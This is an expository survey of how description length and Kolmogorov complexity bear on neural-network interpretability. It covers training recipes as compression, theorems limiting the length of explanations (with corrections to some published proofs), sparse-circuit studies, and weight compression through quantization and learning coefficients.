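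Language models are different because their data come from outside. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets anyone train a small chatbot for about $100. The project has around 8,000 lines of code and produces a model with 561 million weights, using about 24 gigabytes of web text in its main training stage. At the same rates as before, the code takes up about 2.6 million bits, the weights 18 billion and the text 192 billion. The recipe is therefore more than ten times as long as the weights. Even if a compression program reduced the text to a fifth of its size, the recipe would be about twice as long as the weights.

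For someone who already has the text D, the bound is K(W|D) ≤ K(T) + K(s) + c, where K(W|D) is the length of the shortest program that produces W when given D. The recipe is then about 7,000 times shorter than the weights. "Run nanochat on this public collection of web pages" is short because it refers to text the reader already has, just as "the third book on your shelf" is a short description of a novel the reader already owns.

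The sender may not need to transmit the whole text, since much of it, such as the exact wording of each page, has little effect on the final model's quality. Finzi and colleagues describe a recipe that avoids sending it. A new model, the student, learns from text sampled from a teacher, which is usually a series of saved versions of the original model. The sender and the receiver both have the current student, so the sender transmits only what the student would not have predicted. Each step takes about d + log(1 + d) + 4 bits on average, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, a measure of how much they differ. The last two terms become negligible when the samples are very long. The receiver gets the student's weights, so the recipe produces a different network with abilities similar to the original's.

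### What a short recipe leaves out

A recipe's length is a poor guide to the complexity of what it produces. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change in steps. A fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any one of them. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps under three of these rules. The three recipes differed only in the 8 bits that specify the rule. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted the row almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, as if the data were random. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more training, because the data contained structure that took a long time to learn.

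Finzi and colleagues conclude that one should measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. For an observer with unlimited computing power, AlphaZero's weights contain almost no information beyond the rules of the game and the training algorithm. For anyone else, having a description of the algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

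*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more extreme recipe. A program draws random weights from a seed until it finds a set that classifies every training example correctly. The seed and the number of draws then describe that network. If one set in 2^1,000 works, the number of draws takes about 1,000 bits to write down, however many weights there are. But no computer could finish the search, and a reader couldn't learn from the description how the network tells a cat from a dog.

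Shortness isn't necessary for understanding either. Ierusalem and Senin imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. At the rates used above, the code is 100 times longer than the weights. They think we would still understand the code better, because programmers know how it works at every level and so can trace how a mistake in one part affects the rest. This isn't always possible for a mistake in a network's architecture.

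Their standard is that a person who understands neural networks, when told that the best model for a task has 100 layers, should be able to reply that 101 would be better. Many engineers who understand a good deal about networks would fail this test. But it identifies something a recipe lacks, which is a way to predict the result without doing the training. The recipe for a Go network explains why the network plays well, since training repeatedly moved it towards the choices of a stronger player. But one has to run the recipe and examine the resulting weights to find out which move the network will make in a new position, or what an ablation would do. So the fact that a description is short is evidence of understanding only if the reader can use it to work out things about the network more easily than by rebuilding the network.

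Lillicrap and Kording could reply that complicated abilities have no better description than the training recipe. If so, the recipe is worth having as the only account people can grasp. But a short recipe doesn't show that an ability lacks a better description, because both tic-tac-toe and Go have short recipes.

### What people choose and what training finds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks, unlike other artefacts, don't have a design that someone could look up, even though engineers write the recipe. In their words, networks "aren't built; they're grown". They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of an information-processing system. The computational level is what the system does and why, the algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries it out. For a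 neural network, engineers choose a goal and know the implementation, which consists of multiplications and additions on a chip, but training determines the algorithm. The recipe therefore describes the goal and the implementation but not the algorithm, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic than Lillicrap and Kording about finding a compressed description of a trained network. In their view, a network that handles new inputs well has learned structure in its training data, and its internal computations contain an explanation that researchers can extract. They say the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call Explanatory Optimism. They don't claim to have proved this conjecture, and they accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty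 shortcuts.

The simplicity of a trained network's mechanism is a result of the training process, so a general preference for simple theories is not a reason to expect it and doesn't support the conjecture. When two hypotheses about the planets fit the records equally well, a physicist has some reason to think the simpler one is more probable, but nobody can change the planets to make it true. Engineers can change a training process, and researchers can measure how often it produces simple mechanisms. Mingard and colleagues measured the tendency of small random networks to compute simple functions. That tendency is a reason to expect simplicity in those networks because it is a fact about how they arise.

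Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran an experiment in which a network could have one kind of simplicity without the other. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to compute the parity of strings of zeros and ones. The training minimized an estimate of the length of a two-part code for the correct answers, with the weights as the rule. They also used a compiler, a program that translates written instructions into weights, to build a transformer that computes parity by a simple method.

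The constructed network needed about 870 bits for its weights and none for the answers. It was correct on all the training strings and all the test strings, which differed in length from the training strings. A network trained on the same objective from random weights also got every training string right, but its weights needed 2.8 million bits and it was correct on only 60.4 per cent of the test strings. A network trained in the standard way scored 56.4 per cent, and guessing would score about half.

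Someone who saw only the training strings could reasonably infer from simplicity that parity had produced the labels, but would be wrong to infer that the trained networks computed parity. A simple solution scored far better on the training objective, but training did not reach it. Based on a smaller test case, Shaw and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is how the weights cluster. A short description needs weights that take a few distinct values, but training settled on a code suited to weights spread around a single value.

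### Making networks that are easier to describe

Engineers often add a penalty to the objective to prevent a network from memorising its training examples, a practice called regularisation. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Both favour small weights, but a small weight doesn't always have a short description. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, give the example of 0.1 and 0.02234. The second number is smaller but takes more bits to write as a fraction, because it is 1117/50,000 and the first is 1/10. A network could in principle store a body of text in the digits of one small weight.

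Abudy and colleagues compared these penalties with an objective that minimises the length of a two-part code, |H| + |D:H|, where the hypothesis H consists of the network's units, connections and weights. They used six artificial languages, some of which required only counting, such as strings of a's followed by equally many b's, while others involved nested brackets, sums or simple English sentences about dogs. For each language, they gave a genetic algorithm a small network that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to networks and kept those that scored better on the objective. With an ideal objective, the search would leave the exact solution only for one that was equally good or better.

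Two of the languages show the range of results. The error is the percentage by which the final network's test score is worse than the best possible score.

| Objective | Matched brackets: length of network | Matched brackets: error | Simple English: length of network | Simple English: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network at the start | 113 bits | 0.0% | 870 bits | 0.0% |
| Description length | 113 bits | 0.1% | 414 bits | 2.0% |
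| L1 penalty | 753 bits | 7.5% | 1,215 bits | 12.6% |
| L2 penalty | 1,140 bits | 10.7% | 1,330 bits | 21.0% |
| No penalty, but a size limit | 353 bits | 15.1% | 2,625 bits | 39.4% |

The description-length objective kept the networks short and exact or nearly exact in all six languages. For simple English it halved the length but introduced a 2 per cent error, and it made a similar trade for a language with two kinds of bracket. A two-part code should behave this way when the training data are limited, because the bits saved on the network can outweigh a few more bits of corrections. When the genetic algorithm could change only the weights and not the connections, the errors were smaller, at most 0.8 per cent.

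Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights slightly at each step. Abudy and colleagues could test only the standard methods with it, because gradient descent relies on calculating how a small change in each weight affects the objective, and the length of a fraction jumps from one value to another. In the three languages they tried, all the standard methods drifted away from the exact solution. For strings of a's and b's, the error was only 0.2 to 0.5 per cent after training, but the weights' description grew from 274 bits to more than 5,500. So a network's function can stay almost the same while the description of its weights becomes 20 times longer. Some of the growth may be superficial, since gradient descent can turn a weight of 1 into something like 1.0037, and rounding might reverse that. Abudy and colleagues used only one strength for the L1 and L2 penalties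 in this experiment.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) suggests that penalties on weight size can sometimes be a reasonable substitute for description length. For one class of networks, it proves that if N is a sum of powers of the absolute weights, as in L1 and L2, the network has a description of N log N bits, up to a constant factor. Only finitely many descriptions are that short, so a small weight in these networks can't store unlimited information in its digits, the problem Abudy and colleagues fear.

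In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed larger networks with a simpler method that works with gradient descent. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

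They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed all other parts of the network at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted Python code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

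The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. Much later, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark.

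Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested lists. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. A training recipe can't provide this sort of prediction about new inputs unless someone runs the network.

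Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Only some of the parts mean the same thing throughout the training data. An account of the circuit is therefore a local summary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study, examined single weights instead of circuits and found a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones interpretable, far more than in dense models.

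It is less clear that sparsity shortens the description of a whole network. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying its position takes about 11 bits and its value 32, so every thousand weights need about 43 bits instead of 32,000. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If most of the extra computing comes from having more weights, most of that saving disappears. When the total number of weights was fixed, greater sparsity made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting code. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

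They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two networks at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Explaining a leading model's entire behaviour this way would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of input, such as those involving deception or refusals. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

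## Theorems on how short an explanation can be

Experiments can't easily settle Gao and colleagues' concern that some abilities have no simple description, because failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists. Mathematicians can prove some limits on how short a description can be without searching for one. Several of the proofs take only a few lines. How much they imply about real networks depends on what counts as part of the explanation.

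### The complexity gap theorem

Rao treats an explanation of a function f as another function, g, that people can use in place of f. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, f and g give different outputs on at least one input if K(g) < K(f) − c, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g is that much simpler than f but agrees with it on every input. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g, whose length K(g) is less than K(f), also computes f. This contradicts the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f.

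The theorem adds very little to the definition of K(f). K(f) is the length of the shortest exact description of f, and the theorem amounts to the fact that no exact description is shorter than that.

Rao's summary of a closely related result, that nobody can explain a model perfectly with anything simpler than the model, is true only if "the model" means its shortest program and not its weights. For the networks with seven-bit inputs that Mingard and colleagues studied, a 128-bit table explains the outputs exactly and is about 3,000 times shorter than the weights. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, we can't use the theorem to find how long the shortest explanation of a particular large network is.

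The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation will give at least one wrong output. Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. That follows if "negligible" refers to worst-case error, but an explanation that errs on one input in a billion could still have negligible average error.

Rao has a stronger theorem for random functions, but its proof contains a mistake. The theorem states that if coin tosses decide the answers to all 2^n inputs, then almost certainly every explanation of up to about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For a table of 1,024 entries, the limit is about 1,014 bits. But a description that lists the first 614 answers and gives "no" for the other 410 would take only slightly more than 614 bits and get about 205 answers wrong, which is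 20 per cent and so less than a quarter.

The mistake is in a step that sums the chance of doing well over all possible explanations of at most k bits. The chance for each is at most e^(−2^n/8), and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) of them, so the total is small only when k is below about 0.18 × 2^n. With that limit the theorem holds, and no explanation shorter than about 170 bits is likely to get three quarters of the 1,024-entry table right. So random functions lack short approximations, though not to the degree Rao states, and a trained network is not a random function.

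Even a network that performs well might compute something simple, in which case the gap theorem would hardly restrict its explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect performance to explanation length. They call an explanation e completely faithful if a fixed program can use e and any input to calculate, as precisely as one likes, the probability that the AI gives each output. They prove that, apart from small terms,

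E[C(Y|X)] ≤ |e| + E[log-perplexity]

Here E is an average over the situations the AI meets, and C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. The log-perplexity is the number of bits needed to encode Y using the AI's probabilities, so it is low when the AI performs well.

The inequality holds because the explanation can serve as part of a code. Someone who has e can work out the AI's probabilities and give short codewords to probable outputs. Y can then be reconstructed from X, e and the codeword for Y, so the combined length of e and the codeword can't be much less than C(Y|X). For example, if right answers take 5,000 bits on average to encode and the AI's probabilities reduce this to 2,000, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 3,000 bits.

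Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI can't perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both completely faithful and understandable to people. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application. They deliberately avoid a more obvious measure of the environment's complexity, the Kolmogorov complexity of the rule that gives the probability of each output, and prove that the same limit doesn't hold under that measure. Such a rule can be complex because of exceptions that almost never arise, and an AI that ignores them can perform well and still have a short, faithful explanation.

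The inequality is less restrictive than this conclusion suggests. A program can always contain the answer it outputs, so C(Y|X) can't be much larger than the length of Y. If a chatbot's answers average 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than 3,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read. It could require a longer explanation for an AI that produces books or images. A faithful account of a chatbot probably needs far more than a few pages, but this inequality doesn't prove that.

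### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Rao's results on local explanations concern L-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs at any two input points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Many neural networks with bounded weights have this property. If such a function has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, one can describe it with an error of at most δ by dividing the input space into equal boxes and recording one output for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes 64 boxes when d = 2 and about a trillion when d = 10.

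Rao's calculation shows only that a certain number of bits is enough, so it doesn't establish Rao's inference that explanations of functions with many inputs must be extremely long. A function that always outputs zero is L-Lipschitz too, and it takes one line to describe. Some smooth functions do need exponentially many bits as d grows, since coin tosses could decide whether each box contains a small bump or a small dip. The theorem doesn't show whether trained networks resemble these. Rao also shows that the data can make the task easier. If a network has 1,000 inputs but the data lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with the tenth power of 1/δ rather than the thousandth.

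A local explanation only has to work for inputs within some distance r of a chosen input x_0. Rao proves that, for a fixed number of bits, the average error of the best local explanations is no greater than the worst-case error of the best global one. This is sound, because one can reuse the global explanation in every neighbourhood. Rao then argues that, when the number of inputs is fixed, a local explanation of an L-Lipschitz function needs only O(log(Lr/δ)) bits, which would make it much shorter than a global explanation.

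When Lr is at most δ, the function stays within δ of f(x_0) throughout the neighbourhood, so that single number describes it well enough. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, about seven bits are enough to state the number.

Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into roughly (Lr/δ)^d subregions, each with its own constant. The proof then counts the bits for r, δ, L and a general procedure that finds the right subregion and returns its constant. But it omits the bits for the constants themselves, or for some way of calculating them, which the program also has to contain. With ten inputs, L = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, there are around ten billion constants, while log2(Lr/δ) is only 3.3.

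The logarithmic bound can't hold in general, because a neighbourhood can be large enough to contain every possible input. If the bound held there, every smooth function would have a very short global explanation, even one with randomly placed bumps and dips.

Local explanations can still be short where the output barely changes, but these are statements such as "near this input, the output is about 0.7", which are rarely what researchers want. "Return the input unchanged" is a more useful summary of the absolute-value network because it holds for all positive numbers, over which the output varies enormously. This summary is short because of the particular function the network learned, and smoothness alone would not make it short.

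### Counting the whole package

Rao's gap theorem compares complete functions, so applying it requires first deciding what an explanation must contain. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers explanations that someone without the network can run on inputs to get outputs and can check for correctness. Such an explanation includes more than a rule. It may also need adapters that translate raw inputs into the rule's terms and the rule's results back into outputs, a selector that chooses between regions, a list of corrections, and a certificate for checking it all.

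The behaviour here is a finite record of inputs and outputs. If a package reproduces this record exactly without help, adding a short fixed program that runs the package on every input gives a single program that produces the record. The package therefore can't be shorter than the shortest such program by more than a constant. The mathematics is again close to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and the paper's more practical contribution is its list of what to count. Experiments on a variety of models showed large gaps between the apparent size of explanations and their size once the omitted items were included.

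A sparse autoencoder's dictionary adds to the length of an explanation in this way. So do the values that the circuit for closing strings reads from other parts of its network, since a stand-alone version of the circuit would have to supply them.

Many uses of an explanation don't require it to stand alone. A researcher who still has the network can test a claim about one neuron by ablating that neuron, without a selector or a certificate. The theorem doesn't limit how short such a claim can be.

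Whether local summaries save anything often depends on the length of the selector, the rule that assigns each input to a summary. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so its table takes 1,048,576 bits. Suppose the inputs fall into eight domains, each with its own 200-bit rule that gives the right answer. If 100 bits are enough to specify which inputs belong to which domain (the input's first three bits might determine it), the complete description takes 8 × 200 + 100 = 1,700 bits, which is more than 600 times shorter than the table.

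Now suppose someone assigned each input to one of eight domains arbitrarily. Naming a domain takes three bits, so the selector alone takes 3 × 1,048,576 = 3,145,728 bits. That is three times as long as the table, which stores only a one-bit answer for each input. The eight rules are as short as before, and each is still correct in its own domain, but together they don't help describe the function.

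A selector can also be nearly simple. If the 100-bit selector leads to a wrong answer on 1,000 inputs, listing those inputs at 20 bits each brings the total to 21,700 bits, or about 2 per cent of the table. The total stays below the size of the table until there are about 52,000 errors, or 5 per cent of inputs. Anyone who can tolerate 1,000 wrong answers in a million can omit the list and needs only 1,700 bits.

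In general, if s is the selector and g_1 to g_n are the local rules, then

K(f) ≤ K(s) + K(g_1) + … + K(g_n) + c

where c covers the instructions for putting them together. So a modest number of short local summaries with a simple selector is already a short global description. In the other direction, the shortest local summary for any domain can't be much longer than the shortest global description, because the global description also works there. A function can have short summaries in every domain and no short global description only if there are very many domains or the selector is complicated.

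The sum may also overstate the length of the global description, because the rules can share parts. If each 200-bit rule consists of the same 150 bits plus 50 bits of its own, the global description includes the shared bits only once and takes 150 + 8 × 50 + 100 = 650 bits.

A network can't implement an arbitrary selector over all its possible inputs, because its weights contain a fixed number of bits and a language model can receive far more distinct texts than that. Its selector must therefore follow from rules that fit in the weights. In a large model these rules could still take up billions of bits, so even a selector that isn't arbitrary could be too long for anyone to read.

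*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains individual decisions of image models using small sets of concepts. The method produced thousands of different explanations for each image, but for most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer were enough to cover all the images. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. This suggests that a few common patterns underlie some behaviours, even when the number of local explanations is unmanageable. The result doesn't establish that a short stand-alone description exists, because that description would have to include a way of detecting the concepts in an image's pixels, and such a detector could be as complex as the model.

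### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) studies this problem for a simple kind of explanation, a sufficient subset of a model's input features. A subset is locally sufficient for one input if keeping its features at that input's values determines the output, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input.

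A function that outputs yes if either of two switches is on can have two equally small local explanations. When both switches are on, either one alone is locally sufficient. The function has only one smallest globally sufficient subset, which contains both switches. If features can vary independently, the smallest globally sufficient subset is always unique, because it must include every feature that ever affects the output and can leave out the rest.

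*Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that certain global forms of explanation are unique in this way. But these explanations identify only which features matter, not what the function does with them. For ten-bit parity, the subset of features that matter is all ten bits, and it is almost certainly the same for a function whose outputs are set by coin tosses.

The paper also shows that global subsets are harder to find than local ones for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. This assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. To find a local subset, a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the output and keep the strongest until the others can't reverse it. To find a global subset, it must determine whether each feature could ever change the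 output, which may mean searching through many combinations of the other features.

For neural networks and decision trees, the local task is harder. This may be because the global subset is unique, so one can find it by testing each feature separately to see whether it ever matters, although even one such test on a neural network may take a lot of computation. Finding a local subset also requires searching through combinations of features, because a feature may be unnecessary alongside some features and essential alongside others.

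Requiring an exact guarantee makes local explanations harder to find and often much longer. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* notes that for general logical circuits, even finding an exact explanation of roughly the smallest possible size is extremely hard. It also notes that allowing a small error can make explanations much shorter. For example, suppose a function outputs yes whenever bit one is on, unless more than 600 of 1,000 other bits are also on. If the other bits are random, "bit one is on" predicts a yes with less than one chance in a billion of being wrong. An exact explanation needs 401 features, because it must also name 400 other bits that are off to rule out the exception. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, reports that exact explanations can be too large for people to understand, which has led researchers to develop versions that hold with high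 probability.

These hardness results describe the worst case, and practical methods can do better on particular networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) speed up the search by reusing results from earlier queries on the same network. They also relax the definition of an explanation to allow for queries that automatic verifiers can't settle. With both changes, they obtained meaningful formal explanations on networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear activations. Each explanation concerns one input, so the work of assembling them into a global description remains.

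### Whether a local explanation is informative

A local explanation can be short, correct and easy to compute without being useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask how much an explanation narrows down what a function might be (*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, 2025). They start with a set F of functions consistent with prior knowledge. Seeing the output f(x_0) rules out the functions that give a different output at x_0, and the explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation there.

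An explanation counts as informative here only if the set of functions remaining after it is less complex than the set before it. The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the original set could, the explanation has done little to limit what f might do elsewhere.

A common explanation method gives the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable, because the function could then do almost anything a tiny distance away. Suppose a function has one input, and at x_0 its output is 3 and its slope is 2. If we also know that its second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, then its output at x_0 + 0.1 must be within 0.005 of 3.2. The gradient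 becomes informative when we have limits on both slope and curvature.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, is uninformative if the function could be any decision tree but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. A counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input that leads to a different decision, is uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative for Lipschitz ones. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around x_0 can also make it informative.

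A broader conjecture behind these results is that a function with useful local explanations for all data points must already be simple. If it is right, local explanations of this type can't substitute for global simplicity, because they are informative only where some global simplicity exists. Günther and colleagues have proved a first version for particular methods applied to tables of data. They treat mechanistic interpretability as a separate approach. The assumptions about F also matter a great deal. Evidence that training favours simple functions, like the tendency Mingard and colleagues measured in small random networks, would justify starting with a smaller set, and a gradient might then be more informative.

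A guarantee that covers a region also has to be trustworthy. In *Auditing local explanations is hard*, an outside auditor sees a model's decisions and their local explanations, then looks for contradictions. The auditor may need a very large number of queries when there are many features, and the number depends on how local the explanations are. For example, with ten features, a region that spans a tenth of each feature's range fills one ten-billionth of the space. Two random queries would almost never fall in the same region, so the auditor would have little chance of catching a wrong explanation.

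### The reader's language

All these lower bounds measure length in a programming language, but people read explanations in terms of concepts they already have. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide the cost of an explanation accordingly:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I)

M is a way of dividing the network into parts. The representation cost L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and the wiring between them. The interpretation cost L_int is the number of bits needed to connect what each part does with concepts the reader understands, so it depends on the reader. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. One can derive the explanation from the parts and the interpretation, so it needs no more bits than they do. A training recipe gives an upper bound on the complexity of the weights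 for the same reason.

These theorems require the explanation of each part to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the part does, within some tolerance. Without this requirement, someone could describe every part as "a mathematical function", which would be correct but uninformative.

Their example is a linear network that uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire. As a single block of 256 weights, the network takes 2,096 bits to describe. Dividing it into three parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, but one part sends information to both the animal output and the colour output. The colour output doesn't use that information, so they remove the connection and its eight weights, which leaves two separate pathways and a description of 1,744 bits.

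The same code allows a shorter description. Two of the remaining parts, which compute the animal output in sequence, are linear, so multiplying them gives a single part with 64 weights. If 8 bits still give enough precision, the network then takes 1,136 bits. Its outputs are the same, but the description omits an intermediate step that the network performs. Length and outputs alone are therefore not enough to choose a description that explains the network's internal steps.

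Gauderis and colleagues also prove that a shorter representation improves the total only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation. Removing the connection to the colour output saves 80 bits, but the explanation would have become worse if the new parts had been so unfamiliar that a reader needed 100 more bits to understand them. An expert and a beginner could therefore prefer different divisions of the same network. In Kolmogorov's theory, description lengths in the two readers' languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant includes all the concepts the beginner has yet to learn.

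We can avoid measuring the effort of interpretation by choosing a code in which shorter representations are always at least as easy to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression then always improves the total. Such a code is hard to find because we would have to know in advance which representations people find easier. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring properties such as sparsity, which researchers already expect to help, and they accept that compression may fail if a network has no simpler parts to find.

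They also cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into pieces with only a few inputs each, where the number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. There can still be billions of pieces. A network's own additions and multiplications are already such a decomposition.

An explanation's length in bits also doesn't measure how long the explanation takes to use. *Explanation* (2023) considers defining an explanation as an algorithm and its input data that together are shorter than the statement they explain. Under this definition, a weather model and its sensor readings could explain a forecast, although nobody can follow the calculation. The paper therefore ranks explanations by both speed and length, and counts a shorter and faster program as a deeper explanation. The ranking changes if a person has to do the calculation. At one multiplication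 a second, a person would take about two years to run the language model with 67 million weights on a single token.

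## How compressible trained networks are in practice

If a compressed file unpacks into a network's weights, the combined size of the file and the unpacking program is an upper bound on the network's description length. This bound depends heavily on the compression method, and the methods engineers use most often are the least informative about what a network has learned.

### Compressing the numbers

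Many language models store each weight in 16 bits, using the BF16 format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (a power of two), and seven give the digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the signs and digits of trained weights look almost random, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. A good code needs about 2.6 bits for each exponent instead of eight, which shortens the file by about a third without changing any weight. *ZipServ* (2026) found nearly the same figure in three other language models.

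This saving has almost nothing to do with learning. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated that numbers drawn at random from a standard bell curve need 2.545 bits each for the exponent. The main groups of weights in an eight-billion-weight language model needed 2.58 to 2.70 bits, so the random numbers' exponents compress slightly better than the trained network's. Both compress because BF16 has exponents for extremely large and small numbers, while the weights and the random numbers mostly fall within a few powers of two.

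Engineers can save more by rounding the weights to a few allowed values, which is called quantization. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods reach four bits per weight or fewer with little loss of performance. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance followed a steady trend from 16 bits down to two, then broke from it suddenly at one bit. Methods near one bit are still improving, however. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needed only about 0.8 bits per weight to match an earlier method's result at 1.0.

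A file of rounded weights still grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little information they contain. Qiu and colleagues consider a network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples. Its training code, random seed and training examples would describe it in very little space, but rounding could not shrink it nearly as far without changing its outputs.

### Counting the settings that work

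A network may depend on the exact values of some weights and hardly at all on others. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) quantify this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* using the local learning coefficient, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many weight settings give the same function. The coefficient describes how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as we tolerate less error.

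Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error exceeds the minimum by w². If we tolerate an excess of ε, any value between −√ε and √ε is good enough. Dividing ε by four halves this interval, so locating it takes one more bit. With d such weights, the good settings fill a region whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and dividing ε by four requires d more bits.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and only their product matters. If the best product is 1, then a = 2 and b = 0.5 work as well as a = 1 and b = 1, so the best settings form a curve. Reducing ε makes the band around this curve narrower but no shorter, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), as if the network had only one weight. A very flat minimum also needs fewer bits. If the excess error is w⁴, it stays within ε on an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so dividing ε by four adds only half a bit to the description.

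In general, when ε is small, the volume of good settings near a trained network is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes only a small correction. In an ordinary model, where every weight matters separately, λ is d/2. Redundancy makes it smaller.

A sender can name a region of good weight settings instead of one exact setting. A region that fills one-thousandth of the space takes about ten bits to name, and a larger region takes fewer. The best tolerance, meaning the excess error allowed per example, depends on the amount of data. With n examples, an excess error of ε on each adds nε to the length of the corrections, so a tolerance proportional to 1/n keeps this added length constant. A finer tolerance would use more bits to describe the weights and save almost none on the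 corrections.

Urdshals and colleagues use this argument to prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The ideal code is the one we could use if we already knew the probabilities that generated the data. For an ordinary model, the leading term is the classical (d/2) log n. With d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, this is 500 × 19.93, or about 9,970 bits. If redundancy reduces λ to 50, the leading term falls to about 1,000 bits. Raising the multiplicity m from 1 to 2 subtracts only about four more bits. The O(1) term could matter more than the multiplicity because, although it stays bounded as n grows, it can be large for a big network.

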